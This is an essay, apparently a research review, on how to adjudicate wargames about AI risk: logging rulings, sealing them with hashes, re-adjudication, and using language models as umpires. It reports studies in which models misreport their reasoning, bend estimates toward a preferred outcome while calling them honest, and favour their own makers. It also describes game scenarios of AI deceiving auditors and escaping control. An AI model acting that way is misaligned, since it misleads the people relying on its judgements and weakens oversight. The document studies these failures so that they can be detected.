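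The most common card, the median and the average can give very different odds. Suppose 11 people judge the halt, and four choose 10 per cent, one 30, one 50, three 70 and two 90. The most common card is 10 per cent, the median is 50 and the average is 46. Using the most common card would let a bloc of four set the odds, so the organisers should choose the rule before they see any cards.

The cards also affect the odds. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1*, a set made for this purpose, has cards for 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent. Someone who thinks a model has a 3 per cent chance of escaping each turn has to choose 0 or 10. Over six turns, a 3 per cent chance per turn gives about a 17 per cent chance of escape, while 10 per cent gives about 47. Letting people write a number would be better for the rare disasters that feature in many AI games.

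Competitive players may also lie. Mouat calls this "voting for yourself" and suggests watching players' direct rivals and barring players from voting on their own actions. In a four-team game, excluding the government and the company from a vote on the halt would leave only two teams, which is a good reason to include observers.

### What tests there are

Mouat lists a "paucity of academic research" among the drawbacks of matrix games, though he says this is improving. The closest comparison of voting methods comes from a study of ordinary group decisions. *New study shows how voting methods affect group decision making* (University of Washington, 2022) reports that groups that took an unofficial poll by "multivoting", where each person has several votes, were 50 per cent more likely to identify the correct option than groups that used plurality or ranked-choice voting.

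Those groups were choosing the best option, and there was a correct answer. Estimating the odds of a halt is a different task. The result is more relevant when an action has failed and the players must choose among several explanations. Giving each player several votes would then let them support both the court case and the move abroad as explanations. The result doesn't show whether a rubric gives more accurate odds than secret estimates. The Great Barrier Reef experiment supports private estimates more directly, though it combined them with discussion.

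Another reason Mouat trusts players over outside experts on some questions is that, in research he cites, role-play predicted decisions in conflicts better than experts did. He would therefore ask an expert panel whether a certain kind of hack is possible, but not how rival groups will respond to one another. In one of the studies behind this view, Kesten Green found that role-play reduced error by 44 per cent compared with game theory. In a review of that study, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that its design favoured game theory and that the true advantage of role-play was probably greater.

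This research concerns what people decide when they play a role. It gives some reason to let the person playing the company's chief executive decide whether to defy the government, but much less reason to let that person estimate whether an audit can detect a hidden aim, since playing the role doesn't teach anyone how audits work.

### Sepinsky's case for open debate

Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA would go further than scoring reasons and let experts debate until they agree on what happens. Burns and colleagues summarise his talk "Leaving the Matrix Behind", in which he describes players explaining what they intended and defending their decisions. He thinks such a debate is a more robust way to weigh the possible outcomes than dice alone, and he wants the decisions to be open to all the players.

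He argues that wargames exist mainly so that players can build a shared story of possible events and use it to understand a situation. For a new subject, nobody knows what numbers to put into a model, so a detailed model offers little advantage. Debate can also reveal connections that no model contains, and everyone can hear the reasoning. He recommends the approach for small groups and for cases where there isn't time to build a model or "good enough" is the best anyone can do.

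AI crises fit this description well. In the example of the halted run, an engineer might point out that companies save copies of a model during training, so if the government cut the electricity, the company would lose only the work done since the last copy and could resume elsewhere. A lawyer might reply that the government should have ordered the company to hand over the saved copies. Each point would add at most 1 to a count of pros and cons, but together they change what "halting a run" means, and a government that heard them might write a better order next turn.

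Debate is less useful for estimating odds. Through debate, experts can establish that a company could resume its run from a saved copy, but not whether the chance that it will is 30 or 60 per cent. If they have to agree on one outcome, they may never estimate its probability. Mouat, by contrast, keeps discussion short because he accepts the view that too much communication makes a group less intelligent. The two approaches are compatible if the experts first debate what could happen and everyone then secretly estimates the odds of each outcome.

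Open debate also takes up everyone's time, as CSIAC notes, whereas umpires who confer in private use only their own. Sepinsky also accepts that people should believe a game's story as much as they trust its authors. This is a serious limitation for a game about AI risk, because a reader who thinks the experts exaggerate the danger has no reason to accept the ending they agreed on, however openly they reached it.

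### When the persuasive argument is wrong

All of these methods reward persuasive arguments, which may be a poor guide to what would happen, partly because some people speak better than others. Mouat warns that matrix games depend on skill with language, which can put some players in multinational groups at a disadvantage. In an AI game, someone who discusses AI risk for a living will have three polished reasons ready, while a former official who knows why such orders get stuck may need time to explain.

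Mouat's remedy is to run arguments like a court hearing. Each side speaks once, and players may interrupt only on provable facts or procedure. Written arguments further reduce the advantage of a confident speaker. In a 1994 game about the Spanish Civil War, players handed in one political and one military argument each turn, and Cordery ruled on them in order of arrival. Wargaming Miscellany reports that this kept up the pace, but it also left players no time to prepare counter-arguments. An AI game could keep the objections by having a neutral person summarize each reason and objection in one written sentence before anyone scores them.

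In a matrix game, it is fair to score the players' arguments when the action consists of persuading someone, because a government that can't make its case ought to have more trouble halting a training run. But a player may be more or less eloquent than the president they play, and eloquence has no effect on whether an audit finds a hidden aim.

A subtler error is to score an argument highly because it tells a familiar story. Most people can easily picture an AI copying itself onto the internet, if only because they have seen it in films. A halt that fails because two agencies spend a week disputing who has authority is harder to picture, but may be likelier. When Cordery wrote that historically based arguments tend to succeed, a reader asked whether that meant arguments that agreed with the popular version of history or with the umpire's. Cordery replied that a good umpire leaves room for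 imagination as long as the proposal is feasible, but the umpire still decides what is feasible.

Scoring can make this worse by rewarding detail. Suppose a player argues that the president will sign the order, the power company will obey it, and the data centre has no generators of its own. An umpire who counts three reasons in favour and no strong objections gives the halt a 92 per cent chance. But the halt requires all three. If each has an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the halt has a 51 per cent chance. Psychologists use the term *conjunction fallacy* for the tendency to find a more detailed story more likely than a simpler one.

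The remedy is to ask whether the action could still succeed if a given reason were false. If it couldn't, the reason is a necessary step, and the players should estimate the probability of each such step and multiply them together. Designers of discovery games should also drop Mouat's automatic bonus for arguments that build on earlier successes. He gives it because such arguments develop the story. But when the arguments are evenly matched, a bonus of 1 raises the chance of success from 58 to 72 per cent, so a game that starts to go badly becomes more likely to continue that way.

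The hardest problem arises when everyone in the room shares one view of AI risk. *Beyond The Matrix*, a British official slide deck on the limits of matrix games, warns that an adjudicator's world-view can bias rulings and that probability cards risk reinforcing group-think. Secrecy stops players from copying one another's cards, but, as with like-minded umpires, it doesn't remove a bias they all share. AI models that score the arguments may share a bias too. The rule that unopposed actions succeed is especially risky in such a group. If a player says that the AI deceives its auditors, and nobody objects because everyone finds that obvious, it becomes a fact in the game without a dice roll.

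Mouat replies that crowds judge well only when their members bring different information and opinions, so organisers have to recruit people who differ in both. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* recommends adding teams with their own interests, because players who want their team to succeed will challenge the main team's ideas. An AI game might add investors who lose money if training stops, or a power company that does not want to cut off its largest customer.

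Such teams will produce more objections, but a player who privately expects disaster may argue the investors' case half-heartedly and then choose the same probability card as everyone else. Real sceptics would do better, and one or two can raise objections that nobody else would think of, even if they can't shift the median. Organisers who can't find real sceptics can at least suspend automatic success for claims about what an AI can do, and have the participants estimate the odds and roll dice.

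## Recording rulings so that others can check them

Umpires who heard the same six arguments for and against halting a training run could put the halt's chance of success anywhere from 42 to 83 per cent. Someone who later reads about the game will probably learn only that the run continued. To check the ruling, they would need to know what the players argued, how the umpire counted the arguments and the result of the dice roll.

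An *adjudication log* records each action, ruling, probability, die roll and reason. Without such a record, umpires can lose track of their own assumptions and let events in the game break its rules. In its study of how wargames go wrong, as summarised by Epstein, CNA called this a "hand wave". Its remedy was to write down the main assumptions behind each assessment.

### What goes into an entry

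The table shows a sample log entry for an audit in the hypothetical four-team game. A recorder who isn't making the ruling keeps the log and fills in every field above the roll before anyone rolls the die.

| Field | What the recorder writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action as submitted | The team's own words | "We pause training. Outside auditors get two months to look for aims we didn't intend." |
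| Information available | What the umpire knew, including secrets | The model has a hidden aim. Last turn's audit reached no conclusion. |
| Rule or table | The row and its version | Audit row, version 2: 1–5 finds the aim, 6–14 no conclusion, 15–20 passes the model as safe |
| Override | Any departure from the rule, and who made it | The lead umpire changes the ranges to 1–3, 4–14 and 15–20 |
| Reasons | Why the umpire chose these odds | "The model read about the last audit and will expect the same tests." |
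| Dissent | Who disagreed, and what they would have done | The second umpire would keep the table's odds, because the company stored the last audit report offline |
| Probability | The final odds of each result, with the time | 15% finds the aim, 55% no conclusion, 30% passes as safe (11:42) |
| Roll | The number, who rolled it and when | 4, rolled by a player (11:44) |
| Ruling | What happened, and who learns of it | No conclusion. Only the company is told. |

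The record has to give the action in the team's own words because the umpire's paraphrase may contain a judgement, such as whether "pause and audit" is one order or two. It also has to give the final probability, after all adjustments. In Epstein's exercise, one AI judge told the player to reach 17 on a twenty-sided die with a bonus of 9, and another asked for 11 with a bonus of 3. Both judges had given the action a 65 per cent chance, although the first target looks much harder.

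The override should have its own field so that readers can see what the rule would have produced. Thomas Yanoschik, who worked on US Army simulations, warned that staff shouldn't overrule a simulation on the spur of the moment. Participants lose confidence in the simulation if staff overrule it without a procedure that the organisers have explained beforehand.

Organisers should choose the log's fields while they are still designing the game. As a general rule, Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub recommends letting the data that analysts need determine the design. Organisers can test a log by asking someone who missed the game to work out from it the state of play at the end of each turn. Epstein built a strict version of this test into his software, which did not report any results until it had recalculated, from the logs alone, every team's resources in every turn of nine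 games.

### What a sceptic could learn from it

A sceptical reader would probably check the roll first. The die showed 4, so under the table's odds the auditors would have found the hidden aim, but the umpire overrode the roll and ruled that they had failed. Without the log, the organisers could truthfully report that two audits in a row had reached no conclusion, and nobody outside the room would know why.

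The umpire's reason depends on the claim that the model had read about the previous audit. The reader can check whether any earlier entry established this. If none did, the umpire made it up while ruling, and the second umpire's dissent suggests that it was false.

A full log would also show patterns that a single entry can't. Suppose it contains nine overrides, and eight of them made the AI harder to control. If each override were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. The umpire might reply that the table was too optimistic. Readers can't tell from the log whether the umpire is right, but they can see that the ending depended partly on this opinion and ask what supports it.

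### Rules, reasons and records

Organisers who call a game transparent may mean that the players knew the rules, that the umpire explained the rulings, or that outsiders can read the record. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Players who know the rules beforehand can object if an umpire invents a new one during the game. A working group of professional wargamers recommended that umpires base their rulings on written rules approved by the sponsor (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, 2017). The sponsor's approval does not protect against a sponsor who wants a particular answer, though, and the group also advised against letting sponsors act as umpires.

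When the umpire gives reasons during play, players can correct a mistake before it affects the next turn. In the example, the company could have pointed out that it had kept the audit report offline. According to the German armed forces' wargaming handbook, which Epstein cites, umpires should explain rulings openly so that players keep their confidence in the game. But an explanation can reveal a secret. If the umpire tells the company that its model "will expect the same tests", the company learns that the model has something to hide. To avoid this, the umpire can tell the players only that the tests were inconclusive and put the full reason in the log.

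Letting observers watch a game or having the umpire explain rulings during play doesn't help people who weren't there. They need a record published afterwards, which lets them check the rulings even if the game was closed to observers and the umpire explained nothing.

### Sealing a ruling until the debrief

Suppose the Chinese team secretly orders its hackers to copy the model's weights. The recorder logs the ruling on this order in full, and the organisers release the entry at the debrief. By then the American team may have lost the game because of the theft, and it has only the organisers' word that nobody rewrote the entry.

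A *cryptographic hash* lets players check that an entry has not been changed, without taking anyone's word for it. A hash function is a public calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long with the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to write a second file with the same fingerprint. The recorder saves the entry, calculates its fingerprint and sends it to every team. At the debrief, the recorder releases the file, and any player can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one sent earlier.

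The file should also contain a long string of random characters. The Chinese team is likely to choose from a limited number of secret orders, so without the random string a player could write out each possible entry, calculate its fingerprint and look for a match.

The same method protects a table of odds that players aren't allowed to see during the game. The organisers send out the table's fingerprint before the first turn and the table itself after the last turn.

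A fingerprint shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when someone wrote it. For that, the organisers need a timestamp from outside their control, such as the players' copies of the email or a timestamping service that signs the fingerprint together with the date. A date from the organisers' laptop proves little, because they can change its clock. For a secret ruling, the recorder should send out the fingerprint of the odds before rolling the die. Otherwise, the umpire could see the roll first and then set the odds to suit it.

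Organisers could still cheat by sealing three tables with different odds and opening the most convenient one. To prevent this, they can number the sealed files and open all of them at the end. They should also send one fingerprint per team every turn, even if the file is empty, because otherwise everyone could infer from a fingerprint that a secret action had taken place. If all the players are in one room, a signed envelope in a player's pocket works nearly as well.

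### Giving the same action to another umpire

*Re-adjudication* means giving the recorded actions of a past turn to another umpire for a new ruling. This audit shows how much the results depended on who was umpiring.

The organisers should first list the rulings behind each finding. In Epstein's exercise, one finding rested on 11 rulings and another on 190. A second umpire can redo all 11, but would need to redo only a sample of the 190. The second umpire should also check overrides and any actions that the first umpire allowed to succeed or fail without a roll. The organisers should then add a random sample from the whole log, drawn after the game so that the first umpire can't know which rulings to write up more carefully. They should report the random sample separately, because including the most disputed rulings would exaggerate how often umpires disagree.

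A small sample gives only a rough estimate. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of his logged actions without seeing the AI judges' rulings. If new odds changed the outcome of 6 out of 40 randomly chosen actions, or 15 per cent, the rate for the whole log could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent.

The second umpire should see the action, the state of the game at that moment, the rule or table, and everything else the first umpire knew. The organisers should hide the first umpire's name, odds, reasons and ruling, any dissent, the die roll, and everything that happened later. Someone who knows that the model eventually seized power will find it hard to give an earlier audit good odds of success. The second umpire sets new odds, and the organisers apply the original roll to them.

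On a twenty-sided die, an action with a 15 per cent chance succeeds on a roll of 1 to 3, and one with a 20 per cent chance succeeds on a roll of 1 to 4. Each additional 5 percentage points adds one more successful number.

| Action | First umpire | Second umpire | Roll | Outcome, first and second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit finds the hidden aim | 15% | 35% | 4 | Fails, succeeds |
| Rival government believes a warning | 40% | 50% | 13 | Fails, fails |
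| Hackers copy the weights | 60% | 45% | 11 | Succeeds, fails |
| Government halts a training run | 50% | 55% | 6 | Succeeds, succeeds |
| Company recovers an escaped model | 30% | 50% | 17 | Fails, fails |

Two of the five outcomes changed, but two actions succeed under each umpire, so comparing totals would show no difference. Similarly, Epstein's panel of AI judges changed 40 of 378 outcomes, 24 to success and 16 to failure, so the number of successes rose by only 8.

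The average odds can also mislead. The second umpire's are 8 percentage points higher, but this understates how much more optimistic that umpire was. The theft is the only one of these actions that makes the world more dangerous, and the only one to which the second umpire gave lower odds. If a lower chance of theft counts as optimism, the second umpire was more optimistic on all five rulings, by an average of 14 points. Organisers should therefore report the gap as a shift towards or away from disaster, along with the number of outcomes that changed in each direction and any finding that changed with them.

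If the first umpire redoes some of the rulings a few weeks later, without the log, reviewers can compare these differences with that umpire's ordinary inconsistency.

Re-adjudication can't show how the game would have ended under the second umpire. If the audit had found the hidden aim in turn three, the company would have given different orders in turn four, and the log contains no rulings on those orders. Re-adjudication also can't show which umpire was right or expose a bias that both share.

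### What organisers keep and publish

Intelligence Rising's facilitators completed report forms for 17 of their 43 games. For the other 26, they presumably relied more on memory. If they were more likely to fill in a form after an eventful game, those 17 games would also be unrepresentative of the rest. CSER lists other evidence the project has collected, including surveys of players before and after a session, observation during play and the facilitators' own assessments. Surveys can show what players learned, but not whether another facilitator would have ruled differently, for example on a government's attempt to nationalise a company.

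RAND has published more about its AI exercises. Smith and colleagues summarise the scenario of the Robot Insurgency exercise, count the participants in each of the four runs by seniority, and explain how analysts drew themes from notetakers' records. They don't include a log of rulings, but this matters less than it would elsewhere because the designers wrote the second turn in advance, and rogue AI agents turn out to be behind the cyberattack whatever the participants recommend in the first. A record of the scenario used in each run would be more useful. Smith and colleagues mention that RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, but they don't list them, so readers can't rule out that one group responded differently from another because it was given a different prompt.

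The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published logs of its sessions. The posts on its *Sitemap* for 2025 include forecasts, policy proposals and replies to critics. Outsiders depend largely on players' recollections, such as Adler's or *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*. The player who wrote the latter had also played in an earlier session, whose scenario featured an unusually worried and competent US government leading an international agreement to pause. Anyone comparing the endings of different sessions would need to know which ones began with such a government.

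Epstein's software logs each ruling along with the reasons for it, the inputs and the judge's confidence. Other researchers have to ask for the logs, and he hasn't released the software. He proposes that anyone who publishes results from AI judges should include an "adjudication statement" covering eight items, among them how far the judge may depart from the rules, how often its rulings contradict each other and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. Most of the items would apply equally well to a human umpire. His own statement lacks the exact versions of the AI models and some of their settings, which he didn't record.

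Military standards for reporting wargames are weaker than one might expect. Downes-Martin and colleagues made honest and complete reporting part of their definition of a valid wargame. They wanted an independent review board that could examine the umpiring and data collection, and reports that disclose what the experts advised and what everyone assumed. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook says umpires should record their reasons for each ruling and their confidence in it, but these are all only recommendations. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, recommended that the Pentagon set requirements or standards for reporting wargame data. The Pentagon agreed and paid for a study, but by December 2025 it had given GAO no update. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* said that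 collecting and sharing games' rules and outcomes is a big problem even inside the Pentagon.

### Rationalisations, arguments and confidentiality

The reasons an umpire logs may not be the real ones. An umpire may feel that an audit ought to fail, set low odds and then think of an explanation. Writing the reasons before the odds helps a little, but it helps more to check whether the umpire applies the same reason consistently. If one audit got poor odds because the model would expect the tests, a later audit with new tests should get better odds. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

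AI umpires can write out reasons for every ruling with little effort, but *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) warns that AI models may misreport their reasoning.

Explaining a ruling can also lead to arguments. Wargamers have a rule of thumb that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, although Epstein could neither trace it to a published source nor test it. Players who understand the reason may equally decide it's wrong. One version of Epstein's software shows the player the umpire's reasoning and allows one rebuttal before the roll. In a live game, the umpire could allow one factual correction per ruling and have the recorder enter any other objection under dissent, for discussion at the debrief.

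Confidentiality is harder to deal with. Current officials took part in RAND's exercises, and officials may speak less freely if their words will be published. Removing names isn't always enough, because a former treasury official playing the treasury secretary is easy to identify in a group of twelve. Some logs might also contain a workable plan for stealing an AI model. Organisers can publish the odds, rolls and rulings but paraphrase the orders. Alternatively, they can let an outside reviewer read the full log in confidence and publish only the results of the re-adjudication. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, so a known critic of the organisers would be a good choice.

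Even a complete public log doesn't change the rulings made during the game. A reader who learns that eight of an umpire's nine overrides went against human control can discount the ending, but the players have already spent the day playing under those rulings. An umpire who expects an audit may also become too cautious and follow the table when it plainly doesn't fit, since nobody gets blamed for following it. Auditors should therefore pick some rulings where the first umpire made no override and ask the second umpire whether there should have been one.

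## Using language models as umpires

A second human umpire would need about 19 hours to rule again on the 378 player actions in Epstein's exercise, assuming three minutes per ruling. Epstein used language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to do this and collected almost twelve full sets of rulings.

Organisers can easily rerun a turn with a language model as umpire. They can give it the same turn 25 times to see how much its odds vary. They can also add one sentence to its instructions, such as "capable models can hide their aims from auditors", and run the turn again to see whether the odds change. A human umpire would remember the first ruling and couldn't forget the added sentence in later runs. The model also writes out its reasons each time without delaying the game.

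Running a language model repeatedly averages out the random variation in its rulings but not its bias. Language models learn about AI risk from much the same articles and stories that human umpires read, and their developers, who have their own stake in the subject, then train them further. The game's designer also still writes the instructions the model follows as umpire.

### One script, nine games

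Epstein's exercise is about what investigators could prove after the Hugging Face break-in. Its seven roles are an AI lab, its rivals, a regulator, the platform, the investigators, a group of sceptics, and the AI agents that come next. Each game lasts six one-month turns, and every role follows a fixed script. Epstein used three standards of evidence about what the agents had intended: their written reasoning, their behaviour alone, or their reasoning backed by a second source. Playing each standard with three sets of die rolls gave nine games of 42 actions each.

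The exercise had produced four published findings, each tied to an event in the game:

- The lab opens a part of the incident that it had kept in-house to outside investigators.
- The actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents.
- The investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics, which is that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted.
- The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work.

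Epstein then replayed the logged actions with the same die rolls under four methods. In the rigid method, a rulebook converts the player's claimed chance of success, p per cent, into a target of (100 − p)/5 + 1, rounded. The roll gains a point for each reason in favour and loses one for each reason against, up to a limit of three. In the semi-rigid method, a judge starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them. In the free method, a judge sets the target itself and treats the player's odds as one more claim to weigh. In the panel method, four models rule separately under the free instructions, and the median ruling is used. The single judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the panel added DeepSeek V4 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.6.

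In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance, so the rulebook set a target of 9. The arguments added a bonus of 2, so a roll of 7 or more would succeed, a 70 per cent chance. Gemini, ruling freely, set a target of 12 with no bonus, a 45 per cent chance. The die showed 10, so the action succeeded under the rulebook and failed under Gemini's ruling.

A boastful player gets better odds under the rulebook than a modest one, so the rulebook isn't a neutral standard. Its odds were also higher than the players' own claims, averaging 74 per cent compared with 59. The AI judges' averages ranged from 67 to 77 per cent.

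### A judge against itself

Epstein also had each single judge rule on the same actions again. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Comparison | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

In a game of 42 actions, running the same judge again would change about six outcomes under free rulings and one to three under semi-rigid rulings. If Opus and Gemini each judged the game once under free rulings, their rulings would differ on more than a sixth of outcomes, but most of that gap would come from each model's inconsistency between runs rather than from different views about AI. After allowing for that inconsistency, swapping the model changed only about 3 per cent more outcomes under either method, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference.

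Epstein expected the semi-rigid judges to vary less because they start from a fixed number. That would make them more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate.

Under identical semi-rigid instructions, Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 92.9 per cent of rulings, while Opus kept it in 16.4 per cent. An organiser who reports only that the judge could adjust the rules therefore leaves out how often it did.

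### From rulings to findings

| Finding | Rulings behind it | Rulebook | AI judges, first runs | AI judges, second runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 games | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Lab opens its records | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| New agents resume the work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 7 |
| Shared weakness named | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

Epstein suggests that organisers count the rulings behind a finding before they argue about how good the umpire is. This is sensible, but the count alone doesn't determine how stable a finding is. The finding that rests on 11 rulings changed less than the one that rests on 15. An outcome changes only when the die roll falls between the two judges' targets, so a finding that rests on a few lopsided rulings can be quite stable.

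As with any re-adjudication, these numbers measure an umpire's effect on rulings, not on a whole game. Epstein fixed the script to separate the umpire's influence from the players' reactions to it. The effect on a whole game could be larger, since early differences compound, or smaller if players work around an unlucky ruling.

Epstein wrote down four predictions in internal notes before the first results. One was that the panel would follow the players' claimed odds less closely than a single semi-rigid judge, and it did. The correlation between claimed odds and target was +0.09 for the panel, against −0.65 for Opus and −0.93 for Gemini, where −1 means that the target mirrors the claim. Part of this difference came from the free instructions that the panel's members worked under, since single free judges had correlations between −0.14 and −0.41.

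He also predicted that the panel would depend less on any one model. Removing a member moved the panel's odds by about 4 percentage points, while replacing a lone free judge moved the odds by 20. But removing one judge of four is a milder change than replacing the only one, so he counts this prediction as partly tested. He expected wide disagreement within the panel to mark fragile rulings, but it did not. His last prediction, that rulings would hold up when players could answer back, remains untested because scripted players can't answer.

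The panel members could also answer "not sure", which the software recorded whenever a model put its confidence below 0.4. Confidence never fell below 0.56 in 1,511 rulings, so an organiser who relied on the models to flag the questions they couldn't judge would have received no flags.

Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that designs and runs wargames, and he discloses that it could profit from wider use of these methods. The exercise was the consultancy's own. Claude models wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the paper under his direction, and a Claude model was one of the judges. Having an outside team repeat the test on another game would provide stronger evidence than further runs of this one.

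### Snow Globe

Snow Globe, an open-source system from the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with the CIA, doesn't require its umpire to produce numbers, as Epstein's judges had to. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) explains that a model acting as "control" collects the players' plans and is told to weave them into a narrative of what happens in the next month. The procedure uses no odds or dice, so someone who reads the log of an AI game run this way could learn that an audit failed, but not whether the umpire judged failure likely.

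The designers add "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction to make accidents happen. In an AI game, a line like that could turn a clean pause in training into a botched one, so any report of the results should include it. Hogan and Brennen list two common faults in the narratives, repetition from turn to turn and plans that no player made. Inventing plans is the worse fault in a discovery game, because an analyst may credit a player with a decision that came from the umpire.

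Hogan and Brennen tested the system on a dispute between two fictional countries, with models playing both leaders and the umpire. In 20 runs of each version, war broke out once when both leaders were told to avoid it at all costs, four times when one leader had permission to start a war, and 14 times when both did. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but the increase to 14 could not. A sentence in each leader's brief was enough to produce that increase. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw frequencies.

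Instructions don't override everything a model has learned. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which the CIA and In-Q-Tel used Snow Globe with six human players, each with an AI assistant. In testing, the small model Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when that didn't suit the character the designers had given it, though a larger model did so less. An umpire with the same tendency might let too many treaties succeed, even if instructed to be realistic. Players may not notice. Everyone who answered the survey after the CIA game agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate".

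### Instructions and the order of arguments

A designer can slant an AI umpire without meaning to. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, reports that experts found this Russia too measured, and that it never made a direct nuclear threat. Wolfe attributes its caution partly to the designers' prompt, which penalised escalation, and partly to the model's training. The AI was a player in that game, but telling an AI umpire to "avoid sensational outcomes" would probably make AI takeovers rarer in the same way.

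The order in which a model reads the material can affect its ruling. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older open-weight models pick the better of two answers, then swapped the order of the answers. The verdict reversed in 55 per cent of cases. An organiser should therefore run each important ruling twice, once with the players' reasons first and once with the objections first, and average the two sets of odds. The organiser should do the same with different wordings that shouldn't affect the ruling. A difference in odds between two wordings is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same wording.

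Awuni and colleagues also checked their models against people. The models matched the human consensus on 57 per cent of 266 items, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 42 per cent. The two human raters had agreed with each other on two-thirds of the items they saw. These items were chatbot answers, and judging them is quite different from judging whether a government can halt a training run. No study yet seems to have compared AI and human umpires on the same wargame orders, which would be a more relevant test. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, two RAND wargamers argue that AI is safest in games on well-studied topics, where organisers can check the results by other means. Losing control of an AI system is a much less studied topic, and the results of a game about it would be harder to check.

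### Stated reasons and real ones

A written reason for every ruling is useful only if it reflects what produced the ruling. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates drifted towards the side that funded the good cause. In one run, with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. In its summarised reasoning, it repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

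An umpire faces a similar temptation when it sets the odds that a repaired model is safe and has been told that everyone dies if it isn't. Organisers can reduce the temptation by asking for the odds before telling the umpire the die roll or its consequences. Epstein's judges, for example, didn't see the roll.

The model also should not roll the die itself. Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between pairs of leisure activities, and its choices correlated strongly (0.82) with preferences it had stated elsewhere. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model could use a clock as a source of random digits, because it often decided what the digits meant after reading them. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model had a coin-flip tool. To be safe, the model should commit to its odds and to what each result would mean before separate software rolls the die.

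A model asked for a rationale may not explain its ruling. Wolfe found that ChatGPT's rationales tended to describe what a move achieved but not why the model had preferred it to the alternatives. Organisers can test a model's stated reasons by replaying the ruling, which they couldn't do with a human umpire. If a model gives an audit poor odds and writes that the AI had read the previous audit report, the organisers can delete that fact and run the ruling another 25 times. If the odds don't rise, the stated reason had little effect on the ruling.

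### Favouring the home company

AI wargames often feature real AI companies, and a language model used as umpire may be made by one of them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own makers. The effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI, on a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism. Finke and Casper found no such effect in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba, and they don't know what causes it in the others.

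Another of Betley and colleagues' tests also found bias in probability estimates. Claude models put a lower chance on the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. An umpire makes this kind of estimate when it rules on whether a scandal will scare off a company's investors.

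Removing model names from the answers works better against favouritism than asking the umpire to be fair. Betley and colleagues had AI agents grade answers labelled with the names of the models that had supposedly written them. Claude favoured answers with an Anthropic label, and OpenAI's agent favoured its own company's label on one of two sets of questions. Asking the agents in general terms to be fair stopped the favouritism in Claude but not in OpenAI's agent, while telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, stopped it in both. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found that models favoured whichever identity the researchers assigned them, true or false, and that telling Gemini to be neutral made no difference. Finke and Casper found no favouritism when they used models to score unlabelled answers.

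An organiser can therefore call the company "Company A" in the umpire's prompt and not mention which model is the umpire. This helps less if details in the scenario identify the company, or if models also play some of the teams. Awuni and colleagues found that models acting as judges supported answers from their own model family 3 to 8 percentage points more than other judges did, apparently in part because that text was more predictable to them. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a similar bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges. The umpire and the AI players should come from different families.

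### How many umpires is a panel of models?

Using umpire models from several developers reduces the effect of bias toward any one company. However, such a panel provides much less independent evidence than the number of models suggests, so it does not fully correct for bias or noise.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT, Claude and Grok models choose the better of two answers. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If the errors of Epstein's four panel members had the same correlation, that panel would be equivalent to 1.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, scoring them against 100 people's answers. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2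 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

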